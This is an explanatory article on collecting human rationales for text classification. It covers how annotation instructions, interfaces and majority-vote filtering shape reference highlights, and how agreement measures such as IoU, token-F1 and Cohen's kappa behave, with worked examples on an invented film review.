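# Human explanations of text classification: collecting them from several annotators, filtering by majority vote, and measuring agreement

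## What human rationales are and how several become one reference

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or hateful, offensive and normal for social media posts. It usually learns from texts that people have labelled. A person who labels texts is an annotator, each text is an item, and the reason an annotator states for a label is a rationale. Researchers collect rationales to train better classifiers and to judge explanations of what a classifier does. To judge explanations, they want one reference answer per item, but if three annotators have explained the label, their rationales may well differ.

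Researchers commonly explain a single decision of a classifier by marking the words that produced it. Some methods score every token (a word or word piece) by its influence on the output, while others select a few tokens and drop the rest. If a classifier labels a review negative and the review calls the film tedious, one would expect "tedious" to be marked. People can mark words too, so researchers can measure the overlap between a person's marked words and a method's.

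### Highlights and free-text explanations

Annotators can explain a classification by marking parts of the text, which produces a highlight, or by writing a reason in their own words, which produces a free-text explanation. Highlights can be single words, longer snippets, whole sentences or, in long legal documents, paragraphs.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, illustrates the difference between highlights and free-text explanations with an example from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it, or do neither. In one sentence a race dog runs on a track, and in the other the dog runs around his yard. The label is contradiction. A highlight can mark words such as "track" and "yard", but the reader has to supply the connection. The free-text explanation states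 it: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, takes this as a reason to class highlights as evidence rather than explanations, because they carry no information about how the marked words lead to the label. That is a fair description, though free text does not reliably do better. Tan quotes an e-SNLI annotator who had to explain why men at a gay pride festival are attending a festival, and who wrote that the men are attending the festival. Free text is also harder to compare. Two highlights of the same text select from the same tokens, so they can be compared token by token, whereas two people can give the same reason in sentences that share almost no words. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, accordingly describe free-text rationales as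 harder to evaluate.

### From training aid to reference answer

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) started the practice of collecting rationales for text classification. Its aim was to help a program learn more from each labelled text, not to evaluate explanations. A program given only a review and its label has to work out which words were responsible for the label, and highlighting some of them narrows the search.

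One of the three authors highlighted reasons in 1,800 film reviews, between eight and nine passages per review on average. For each passage the team made a contrast copy of the review with that passage deleted, and then trained the classifier to be less sure about the copy than about the original. Write **x** for the word vector of a positive review, **v** for the vector of its contrast copy and **w** for the classifier's weights. The extra condition is then

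**w** · **x** − **w** · **v** ≥ μ,

where μ is a margin that the team tuned on held-out reviews. The sign flips for negative reviews, and the program may violate the condition at a cost. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

This method requires only that the deleted passage was some evidence for the label, so a highlight need not be complete or the only right answer. Zaidan and colleagues thought of highlighting as a noisy process that reflects the annotator's decision procedure imperfectly and incompletely, and they wanted a model that allowed for limited patience, sloppiness and bias. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) built such a model in *Modeling Annotators*, in which an annotator who knows the right weights chooses rationales partly by chance.

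Sen, Samory and colleagues distinguish three uses of rationales in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*. The first two are as extra supervision for a classifier and as training data for programs that predict which passages people mark. In the most recent and more demanding use, rationales serve as ground truth, the reference against which researchers score a model's explanation. They trace this use to the analogy that, because people's labels are the ground truth for predictions, people's rationales should be the ground truth for explanations.

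*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with human rationales into a benchmark with a common format and standard measures of how far the passages a model marks agree with those marked by humans. One of the seven is the film reviews, whose highlights were originally collected to help train models. The original annotator had not tried to mark all the evidence, which was a problem for testing, so the ERASER team hired two people to highlight the 200 test reviews again.

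A year later, for *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected a class, a target community and highlights for about 20,000 social media posts. Researchers still use that dataset in the same role. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), for example, describes it as containing the "ground truth of explainability".

### Three different questions

A person who explains a decision about a text may be answering any of three questions, and it is easy to mix them up.

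An annotator may be explaining her own label. In a collection of 5,000 Yelp reviews, described in Utrecht University's online list of rationale datasets, three workers per review chose the sentiment and highlighted all the words that indicated it. Here the rationale is at least a report on the annotator's own judgement, but it may still be wrong. Tan cites classic psychology work by Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people's accounts of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate, and argues that someone can label a text without being able to explain the label.

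An annotator may instead be explaining a label that came from somewhere else. For example, the author who annotated the 1,800 film reviews highlighted support for labels that the reviews already had. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that asking for such an explanation assumes the annotator believes the label, or at least finds it likely. If she is uncertain, her explanation "may be at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They recommend taking the label and the explanation from the same person or, where that is impossible, also asking the explainer whether she agrees with the label.

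Someone may also want to know why a model produced its output. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers this question in *Adversarial NLI*. Each worker received a passage and a target label, and had to write a sentence that would make a model mislabel the pair. If the model did so, the worker was asked to explain why it had failed. One passage reported the assassination of a Mexican editor, and the worker wrote that another individual "laid waste" to him. The worker first defended the label, since an assassination requires a second person, and then guessed that the system did not recognise the phrase. Another worker, writing about melee weapons, explained why the label was right and did not mention the model.

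An outsider's explanation of a model's behavior is a conjecture, and Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) tested how good such conjectures were in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*. In the simplest version of the test, they counted an input word as important to the annotator if it also appeared in the written explanation. They then used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to estimate how much each input word had influenced each of eight models, and correlated the two. As a baseline, they paired each input with an explanation of a different input. The correlation exceeded the baseline by 0.21 for the best model and by 0.04 for one of the largest, so the explanations carried some information about the models, but not much. The size of the gap also depends on how well integrated gradients identifies the words a model used, and the researchers acknowledge that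 their field has not agreed on which attribution method to trust.

Some cases are mixed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question and wrote down how they arrived at the prediction. Their rationales are about a model, but they explain the participants' own guesses.

Most datasets collect explanations of the label. Prasad and colleagues chose Adversarial NLI for their test because other explanation datasets for the same task, including e-SNLI, cover only why the label is correct. It is less clear how many datasets have people explain labels they chose themselves and how many give them a label to explain. Wiegreffe and Marasović write that people are often given the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues list some forty sets of rationales for text classification, but the proportion can't be determined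 from their list because they deliberately excluded rationales for pre-defined decisions. Some of these rationales are still on the list, in the 2007 film reviews and in two sets by Mohseni and colleagues for which, according to Utrecht University's notes, workers received the label along with the text.

The question people answered affects what a comparison with a model can show. Plausibility is how well a model's explanation matches what people find a convincing reason. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model used. Human highlights usually give reasons for a label, so overlap with them is evidence of plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by deleting words and observing the model's output.

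### The steps from request to reference

Five steps lead from the request to a usable reference: labels, a label filter, highlights, merging and scoring. An invented review makes them easier to follow. It reads "The plot is not good only loud and very long", which is ten tokens, and annotators A, B and C all label it negative. They mark these words:

| | The | plot | is | not | good | only | loud | and | very | long |
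|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | × | × | | × | | | |
| B | | | | | | | × | | | × |
| C | | | | × | × | | | | × | × |

Every later step depends on the labels, because a highlight that supports a wrong label is a reason for the wrong answer. This is a concern for HateXplain. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a new model's predictions differed from the dataset's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of them problematic, including some labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. This figure is not an error rate for the dataset, because the researchers reviewed only posts where the prediction and the label differed, and one would expect wrong labels to be more common there.

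A label filter is a rule that removes items because annotators disagreed on the label. The majority rule keeps an item if more than half of the annotators chose the same label, and the unanimity rule keeps it only if all of them did. The invented review passes both. If C had labeled it positive, it would have passed only the majority rule. Anyone who kept it would also have had to decide what to do with C's highlight, which would then have been a reason for the positive label.

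Filtering can come before or after highlighting. The Yelp workers labelled and highlighted text in one task, so any filtering had to come afterwards. HateXplain collected highlights only after a majority had judged a post hateful or offensive, so normal posts have no highlights.

Merging combines the surviving highlights into one rationale, which can be hard or soft. A hard rationale either includes or excludes each token. DeYoung and colleagues, for example, took a majority vote on each token when they compared individual annotators with the group. A soft rationale gives each token a weight that reflects how many people chose it. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* does something close to this, averaging the annotators' vectors into one for each message. Later users cannot always merge the highlights differently. Wiegreffe and Marasović identify four highlight datasets whose makers collected more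 than one explanation per item but released only one.

Researchers then score an explanation method by comparing the words it marks for the classifier with the merged rationale. Two measures are common for hard rationales. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens the two highlights share, divided by the number of tokens in either. Token-F1 is twice the number of shared tokens, divided by the summed lengths of the two highlights. When a method gives every token a number instead, DeYoung and colleagues check whether the human-marked tokens rank near the top.

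After merging, the comparison no longer uses the separate highlights from A, B and C. If the method marked "loud" and "long" in the invented review, it would match B exactly, but its score would depend on how B's highlights had been merged with the other two sets. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn about the same problem in datasets that contain only one explanation where several would be acceptable. A model's explanation can score lower because it differs from the recorded one, even if people would find it plausible.

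## How the request shapes the rationale

Researchers have phrased the request for highlights in many ways. Some ask annotators to mark every word that supports the label, while others ask for just enough words to convince a reader. Researchers also decide who annotates, whether annotators mark words while reading or afterwards, and whether they can select a whole phrase by dragging the mouse. Any of these choices could change the highlights, and so the reference answer, even if people's views of the text stay the same.

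### All the evidence, or enough of it

In the invented review "The plot is not good only loud and very long", the words "not good" are enough to justify the label negative, and "very long" is more or less enough too. If the instructions ask for enough evidence to justify the label, an annotator can stop after either phrase, so two annotators can mark entirely different words while both following the instructions. If the instructions ask for all the evidence, an annotator should mark "not", "good", "loud", "very" and "long", which is half the review. The difference is greater in a longer text, where a reviewer may give a dozen reasons when two would be enough.

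Some projects ask annotators to mark enough text to support the label, and others ask them to mark all the relevant text. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reprints the instructions for the 2007 film reviews, which told annotators to "mark enough rationales to provide convincing support". Herrewijnen and colleagues quote a later project on aviation incidents that borrowed this phrase and added that nobody had to "go out of their way to mark everything". Another project wanted highlights that were "short and coherent, yet sufficient for supporting the label". For Yelp-HAT, the set of 5,000 Yelp reviews described earlier, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, asked for "ALL" the words that indicated the sentiment. (This is a different team from Sen, Samory and colleagues.) Herrewijnen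 and colleagues found very few projects that explicitly asked for everything. Many requests don't specify how much to mark, such as one for the sentences "most useful for your decision".

Incomplete highlights make scores less accurate when researchers use them to evaluate explanation methods. A method loses points for marking good evidence that the annotator left out. It can also score too high. If the annotator highlighted only "not good" in a review, a method that marks just those two words matches the highlight exactly, even though it misses the reviewer's other complaints.

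For this reason DeYoung and colleagues collected comprehensive highlights, in which annotators mark all the supporting evidence, for parts of three ERASER datasets. They considered the other four more or less complete already. For 200 film reviews, they hired two fluent English speakers, who practised on six reviews that the team had also annotated and then needed about five minutes per review. Four medical professionals highlighted 125 articles about clinical trials, at 31 minutes and $13 per article. For 199 Wikipedia articles with yes/no questions, the team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to collect three highlights per article. Those took 21 minutes on average, much longer than the team had expected, so the fee of $1.50 came to about $4.30 an hour.

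In the validation data, the comprehensive highlights cover 19.10% of the film-review text, compared with 7.45% for the original highlights. For the medical articles, they cover 4.47%, compared with 1.38%. The film-review annotators marked about twelve passages per review instead of eight, and the passages were about twice as long. The medical articles had five marked passages per question instead of one or two, but the passages were about the same length.

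The request may not explain all of this increase, because different people made the two sets of highlights, apparently on different reviews. It is also hard to tell exactly what the annotators were asked to do. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked the documentation for all seven ERASER datasets. For the three with new highlights, they found who did the work and what they were paid, but no detailed instructions. For the other four, they found the instructions, but not the workers' qualifications or pay.

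### Wording, examples and the mouse

In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test by giving all 332 participants the same ten film reviews (2,254 words in total) and changing only the request. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and, on the next screen, marked the words that supported their label.

The first phase compared six sets of instructions. One used the opening of the 2007 wording, which asks for "the most important words and phrases", and another used the Yelp-HAT wording, which includes the word "ALL". A third asked only for words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews. Two told participants to aim for 10% to 20% of the words, and one of these came with a running counter on the screen. The sixth was a neutral baseline.

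The wording of the instructions made little difference to how much text participants marked. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the instructions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants given the same instructions differed far more from one another. Under the 2007 wording, a quarter of them marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

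This result is weaker evidence against the ERASER figures than it seems. Sullivan and colleagues used a version of the 2007 wording that lacks the sentence about marking enough, so they compared "most important" with "ALL", not "enough" with "all". They also analysed only 18 people per set of instructions. With standard deviations of four to seven percentage points, they could easily have missed a real difference of three or four points, though they would probably have detected a gap of almost twelve points, as in the ERASER film reviews. Perhaps one word in capitals has little effect, and the ERASER annotators understood what the team wanted because they had practised.

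Changing the interface had a much larger effect. With the 2007 wording and the ability to drag the mouse across several words at once, the median participant marked 14.2% of the words. This fell to 5.7% when participants had to click each word separately, and to 4.5% when the instructions also said "words" instead of "words and phrases". Participants could still mark a whole phrase by clicking every word in it, but they may have avoided the extra effort or thought harder about each word.

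The shorter highlights also contained different words. One review calls a film the "worst movie I have seen". All 18 people in each of these three groups marked "worst", but nine marked the whole phrase when they could drag, three when they had to click, and one when the instructions also asked only for words. Adjectives made up 17% of the marked words in the first group and 37% in the last. Shorter highlights may suit a method that scores single words, but they lose context. For example, marking only "interesting" in "not very interesting" suggests a positive opinion.

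Sullivan and colleagues also asked some participants to mark evidence for the label they had rejected. The median participant marked between 3.5% and 4.8% of the words. In two of these three groups, more than 70% of people marked at least one word as evidence for both labels, for example "not very interesting" for negative and "interesting" for positive. A request for all the evidence normally means all the evidence for the chosen label, so even a comprehensive highlight leaves out the evidence against it.

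The researchers counted how many participants marked each word and correlated the counts between groups. With all 18 people per group, the correlation between any two sets of instructions was at least 0.91, but with three people drawn at random from each group it fell to about 0.6. Three annotators per text is a common number (Yelp-HAT has three), and a reference built from so few depends a good deal on which people take part. The effect of the interface persisted even in the full groups, where the click-only highlights correlated with the others at only 0.76 to 0.84.

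Chiang and Lee found wordings that do make a difference. They took 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 multiple-choice questions that test common sense, and had three Mechanical Turk workers mark each one. The workers saw the correct answer and marked words that justified it, rather than choosing a label themselves. Four of the seven instructions were vague, asking for words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two others were also vague but added examples, with either short or long highlights. The last told workers to mark a word if "removing it will decrease your confidence" in the answer. The table shows the average share of words that workers marked.

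| Instruction | Film-review sentences | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% |
| Parts that support it, with short examples | 36% | 33% |
| Parts that support it, with long examples | 45% | 38% |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 20% |

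The four vague wordings show no consistent order, which fits the result of Sullivan and colleagues. For example, asking for "critical" words gave shorter highlights than asking for supporting words in the film reviews, but longer ones in the questions. The removal test gave the shortest highlights in both. Function words such as "the" and "is" made up about 10% of the words marked under this test, compared with 16% to 28% under the other instructions, because deleting them rarely changes anyone's answer. Long examples also led people to mark longer highlights than short examples did.

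The removal test can miss evidence that annotators would mark if asked for all the evidence, or for just enough of it. If a sentence contains two equally strong negative words, deleting either one may hardly lower a reader's confidence, because the other remains. An annotator who applies the test strictly could then leave out both. Chiang and Lee did not examine such cases, which seem likely in long reviews that make the same point several times.

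In both experiments, ordinary changes to the wording of the instructions had little effect on highlights. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the experiments as showing that instructions greatly affect highlights, which is true of the removal test and the examples.

The request can also change which explanation method scores higher. Chiang and Lee trained a classifier for each dataset and scored five explanation methods by their chance-corrected agreement with the closest of the three annotators. On the film reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.47 against highlights from the removal test, and a simpler gradient method scored 0.42. Against highlights from the long examples, integrated gradients scored 0.34 and the simpler method 0.41. The classifier and its explanations were the same in both comparisons, so only the request to the annotators differed. This reversal comes from 100 sentences and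 did not recur on the common-sense questions, where the simpler method scored higher under every instruction.

Occlusion scores a word by hiding it from the classifier and observing the change, which is similar to the removal test. It reached its best film-review score, 0.34, under both the removal test and one of the vague wordings, so the similar procedure did not necessarily lead to more similar highlights.

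### Marking while reading or afterwards

The 2007 instructions let annotators mark passages as they noticed them. This is quick, but annotators may mark words that seemed important before they had decided how to classify the text. If they read the whole text first, they can choose words that support their final judgement.

Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues tried both before they collected Yelp-HAT. They first ran a trial on Mechanical Turk to see whether workers took the task seriously, using 50 reviews of exactly 50 words and 50 of exactly 100, with two workers each. Workers spent more time on the longer reviews (70 seconds instead of 44) and marked more words (13 instead of 9). The team concluded that workers were not choosing at random. The numbers are weak evidence for that, since someone who marks a fixed share of words at random would also mark more of them in a longer text. The team also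 looked through the highlights by eye, which is a more reassuring check.

Eight people then took part in a pilot, each using a different method for each of two tasks. In one method, they read first, decided on the sentiment and then reread to highlight. In the other, they marked freely while reading. Half started with the first method and half with the second. Agreement, the percentage of participants who selected the same phrase, was 73% for reading first and 69% for marking while reading. Reading first also came slightly closer to the team's predefined answers (3.30 against 3.10 on its scale). It produced fewer selections that went against the chosen sentiment, although such selections were possible in only one review. Four participants preferred each method.

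Eight participants are too few to establish that reading first makes people agree more. Each person accounts for 12.5 percentage points on any one phrase, so the four-point gap would appear if a single participant had decided differently on about one phrase in three. A difference in the other direction would not be surprising in a second group of eight. The pilot was still a reasonable way to pick a procedure when the team had to pick one.

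The team chose reading first for the main collection and later merged the resulting 15,000 highlights by both intersection and union. Workers marked about 10 to 12 words in reviews of 50 words, 15 or 16 in reviews of 100, and 25 to 27 in reviews of 200. The share therefore fell from over 20% to about 13%, even though the instructions asked for all the relevant words. Longer reviews may contain more description and less opinion. Workers may also have stopped once they felt they had marked enough, in which case they left some relevant words in long reviews unmarked despite the instructions.

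### What asking for reasons does to the labels

Asking annotators for rationales also affects their labels. In *Modeling Annotators* and the 2007 study before it, the researchers trusted their annotators, so the quality of the labels was hardly in question. It is in question on crowdsourcing platforms, where workers are paid per task and can click any label and move on. A worker who has to give a reason must at least look at the text. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues suspected that inventing a believable reason for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly.

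They tested this by having Mechanical Turk workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search query. One version of the task asked only for the judgement. A second also asked workers to paste in a supporting excerpt of two or three sentences. It specified a length because workers in earlier trials, given no guidance, had pasted in too little to reveal their thinking. In a third version, one worker gave a judgement and an excerpt, and others reviewed them. Each version covered 700 pages with five workers per page, for a total of over 10,000 judgements. Kutlu and colleagues later published a longer analysis of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

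The researchers compared the workers' judgements with official ones from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations that employs trained judges. A single worker's yes-or-no judgement was correct 65% of the time when the worker was not asked for an excerpt and 80% of the time when the worker was. Agreement among workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The majority vote of five workers was correct 84% of the time without excerpts and 92% with them. The researchers did not use the excerpts to calculate these figures, so the gains came from the request alone.

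The researchers also raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 92% to 96% by discarding judgements whose excerpts shared little text with anyone else's. Judgements were correct 85% of the time when one reviewer had checked them and 96% of the time when four had. The filtering result may not be robust, though, because Kutlu and colleagues mention an earlier study of theirs in which the same kind of filter lowered accuracy.

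The main comparison may also be flawed. Both versions paid five cents, and the one with excerpts looks like more work, so careless workers may have avoided it. Kutlu and colleagues raise a version of this concern. In the 43% of the data that survived a later loss, they found that the excerpt task had not attracted more experienced workers. Accuracy rose among experienced and inexperienced workers alike. Experience is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the more conscientious workers may still have chosen the excerpt task.

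The gain may not carry over to easier tasks. In Sullivan and colleagues' study, participants agreed unanimously on the sentiment of six of the ten film reviews and almost unanimously on the rest, so asking for reasons could hardly have improved their labels. Relevance to a search query is harder to judge, and individual workers who gave no reason were wrong a third of the time.

Estimates of the extra time vary widely. In the 2007 film reviews, highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time. Sullivan and colleagues found that it took 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, or 3.8 times as long when participants also marked evidence for the opposite label. In the relevance experiment, workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. To rule out that these times were short only because slow workers had left, the researchers followed the experienced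 workers through their first 20 tasks and found that they sped up.

The tasks differ enough to explain much of this gap. Pasting in one excerpt is less work than marking every important phrase in a review, and the film-review participants had only ten reviews to practise on. The near-equal times also come from only the 8% of workers who reached 20 tasks, although this group supplied about half of the judgements. For highlights detailed enough to score explanations, two to two and a half times the labelling time seems the safer estimate.

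Whether rationales are worth the extra annotation time depends on the purpose. Sullivan and colleagues point out that a team that wants to train a classifier could collect 2.5 times as many labels in the same time. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a study in which one document with rationales was worth as many as 20 without, so rationales can still be the better use of that time. A team that wants to evaluate explanations needs rationales, because it can't learn from labels alone which words people find convincing.

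### Crowd workers and experts

Crowd workers supplied most of the highlights discussed so far, and their quality varies widely. Chiang and Lee first recruited workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients had accepted. Although the instructions said that a submission with no marked words would not be paid, about 17% of submissions on the common-sense questions were empty among workers with approval rates above 80%. Raising the threshold to 95% cut this to about 1.7%, but some people still marked only the first word of each text, or punctuation and function words apparently at random. Some workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification also did consistently poor work. The researchers eventually set ten trial tasks and chose workers by hand, and used only these workers to compare instructions.

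Free-text explanations have similar problems. The crowd workers for CoS-E, the source of the common-sense questions, wrote explanations as well as highlighting words. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that 119 of the 1,221 questions in the development set had the same explanation, "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", which seemed to fit only one of them. Workers can reuse a sentence this way because free text, unlike a highlight, doesn't have to come from the text being explained.

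Careful recruitment can help. The same researchers asked crowd workers from their own list of proven workers to judge 100 of the explanations, and the workers agreed with them on 92. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) used workers with approval rates of at least 98% to rate the quality of free-text explanations, but their agreement was only 0.139, where 0 is chance. The team replaced them with research assistants, who had to pass a test after training. In both studies, people judged explanations written by someone else, which is a different skill from giving their own.

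Domain experts seem the obvious choice for specialised texts, and Herrewijnen and colleagues expect their rationales to be especially useful as reference answers, but cite no test of this. The relevance experiment compares ordinary workers with trained judges, but only on labels. The majority vote of five workers who gave excerpts matched the official judgements 92% of the time, not far below the 95% that one of the researchers reached on a sample of 200 pages. The ERASER medical articles can't be used to check whether medical professionals agree on highlights, because DeYoung and colleagues assumed that they would and paid for only one comprehensive highlight per article.

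## How agreement between rationales is measured

When two or more people highlight the same text, researchers can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely the annotators' answers match. Herrewijnen and colleagues found many measures in use and concluded that agreement between rationales is often low and varies between annotators and tasks. Different measures can also give very different numbers for the same highlights.

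### Six measures on one short review

In the invented review "The plot is not good only loud and very long", annotator A marked "not", "good" and "loud"; B marked "loud" and "long"; and C marked "not", "good", "very" and "long". To compare two annotators, let *a* be the number of tokens both marked, *b* the number only the first marked, *c* the number only the second marked, and *d* the number neither marked. For A and B, *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *d* = 6.

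Raw agreement is the share of tokens on which the two people made the same decision:

raw agreement = (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = 7/10 = 0.70.

Six of those seven tokens are words such as "the" and "is" that neither person marked. IoU and token-F1 leave them out:

IoU = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) = 1/4 = 0.25

token-F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 2/5 = 0.40.

For a single pair of rationales, token-F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so either score can be calculated from the other. Token-F1 is higher unless both scores are 0 or both are 1.

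Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. A marked 30% of the tokens and B marked 20%. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would both have marked a given token 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2) and both left it unmarked 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). The expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is therefore 0.62. With *p*ₒ for the raw agreement,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.21.

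Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything below 0 is worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators and is based on disagreements. The documentation of GATE, a toolkit for processing text, describes it as only slightly different from a version of kappa for several annotators. A, B and C form three pairs, which makes 30 comparisons over ten tokens, and 10 of those are disagreements. The observed disagreement *D*ₒ is thus 0.333. For the expected disagreement *D*ₑ, put all 30 decisions (9 marks and 21 blanks) in one pot and draw two at random. They differ with probability 2 × 9 × 21 / (30 × 29) = 0.434. Then

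α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ = 1 − 0.333 / 0.434 = 0.23.

| | A and B | A and C | B and C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Token-F1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| IoU above 0.5? | no | no | no | |

The last row is a simple version of the thresholded IoU score, which DeYoung and colleagues borrowed from computer vision because they thought requiring an exact match would be too harsh. Two highlights count as a match if their IoU exceeds 0.5, and no pair here meets that threshold.

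DeYoung and colleagues define the score for separate passages, which changes the result. A has two passages, "not good" and "loud", and B has "loud" and "long". One passage in each highlight exactly matches one in the other, so A and B score 0.5 instead of failing. A and C also score 0.5, because both marked "not good". B and C score 0, because B's "long" and C's "very long" have an IoU of exactly 0.5 and a match must be above 0.5. Herrewijnen and colleagues give "a really nice film" and "really nice" as an example of agreement. These also have an IoU of exactly 0.5, so the example is correct only if an IoU of 0.5 counts as a match.

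A threshold can also make similar highlights look very different. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a hate-speech classifier on the words that most annotators had marked and another on the words that any annotator had marked. When their highlights were compared with human ones, the two versions had similar token-F1 scores, 0.50 and 0.53, but their scores with the 0.5 threshold were 0.14 and 0.50. Presumably many of the first version's explanations fell just short of the threshold.

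### The same highlights in a longer text

If 90 tokens of plot summary were added to the review and nobody marked any of them, the annotators' opinions and highlights would be the same as before.

| | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raw agreement | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Mean token-F1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Mean IoU | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mean kappa | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Alpha | 0.23 | 0.43 |

IoU and token-F1 ignore *d*, so they do not change. Kappa almost doubles because the same overlap is less likely to occur by chance in the longer text. Two people who each mark a few words at random will often pick some of the same ones out of ten, but rarely out of a hundred.

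If the text grew further, mean kappa would approach 0.43, the mean token-F1. One can see this by writing kappa in terms of the four counts:

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)].

As *d* grows, the terms without *d* stop mattering. The *d* in the remaining terms cancels, which leaves 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), the formula for token-F1. Kappa is therefore close to token-F1 on long articles but can be much lower on single sentences.

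This affects comparisons between datasets. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses three datasets whose texts average 21, 200 and 945 tokens. Even if annotators overlapped equally in all three, kappa would still tend to be lowest for the shortest texts.

They still prefer kappa to F1, because F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement. If two people each mark a share *p* of a text at random, their token-F1 will be about *p*. Annotators highlighted 29% of the text in one of Brandl and Eberle's sets of film-review sentences, but only 4% to 7% in their news articles about forced labour. A token-F1 of 0.35 would therefore be barely above chance for the film-review sentences but far above it for the news articles.

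Results without a chance correction can therefore look better than they are. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) scored explanation methods by their token-F1 against human highlights. On sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, random marking scored 0.39, while twelve established methods scored between 0.32 and 0.36. The margins of error are about ±0.055, so these methods may not be worse than chance, but there is no sign that they are better. Only Mihaila's own method, at 0.47, scored above random marking.

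Neither type of measure is enough on its own to compare datasets with texts of different lengths. Token-F1 and IoU do not correct for chance overlap, and kappa counts every token that nobody marked as agreement. That is reasonable if annotators considered those tokens and rejected them, but less so if the extra text is a cast list. GATE's documentation similarly lists marking names in a text as a task to which kappa does not apply. To make a comparison meaningful, researchers should report token-F1 or IoU together with kappa, the average text length and the share of tokens that people marked.

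They should also say whether they calculated kappa for each text and averaged the results, or pooled the tokens of all texts. If the 90 extra tokens were a second text in which nobody marked anything, pooling it with the review would raise mean kappa from 0.22 to 0.42. Averaging would be impossible, because kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0) for a text that both annotators left unmarked.

Kappa also gives odd results when one annotator marks nothing in a text and the other marks something. *ragR* (2026), a paper about a software package for evaluating question-answering systems, has an example with yes/no judgments. Two people judged whether the source text supported each of 30 statements. One answered yes every time and the other answered no once, so they agreed on 29 of 30. The agreement expected by chance is also 29/30, which makes kappa 0. On another task in the same experiment, the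 two people also disagreed on one item in 30, but weighted kappa was 0.79.

*ragR* also reports Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays high in such cases. It would be a poor choice for highlights because almost any two short highlights in a long text would appear to agree. AC1 for A and B is 0.52 in the ten-token review and 0.97 in the hundred-token one.

### Comparing annotators with their own majority

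The comparisons so far have been between two annotators. Some researchers instead compare each annotator with the majority vote, which raises agreement scores because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

In the invented review, at least two annotators marked "not", "good", "loud" and "long". When each annotator's choices are compared with these four words, kappa is 0.78 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.58 for C. The mean kappa is 0.64, compared with 0.22 between individual annotators. Mean token-F1 is also higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.43.

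DeYoung and colleagues used this method for three of the ERASER datasets and found mean kappas of 0.62 for the Wikipedia questions, 0.71 for the film reviews and 0.74 for e-SNLI. They call agreement "substantial or better" in all the datasets they measured. The invented review would also meet that standard, even though its annotators agree on little.

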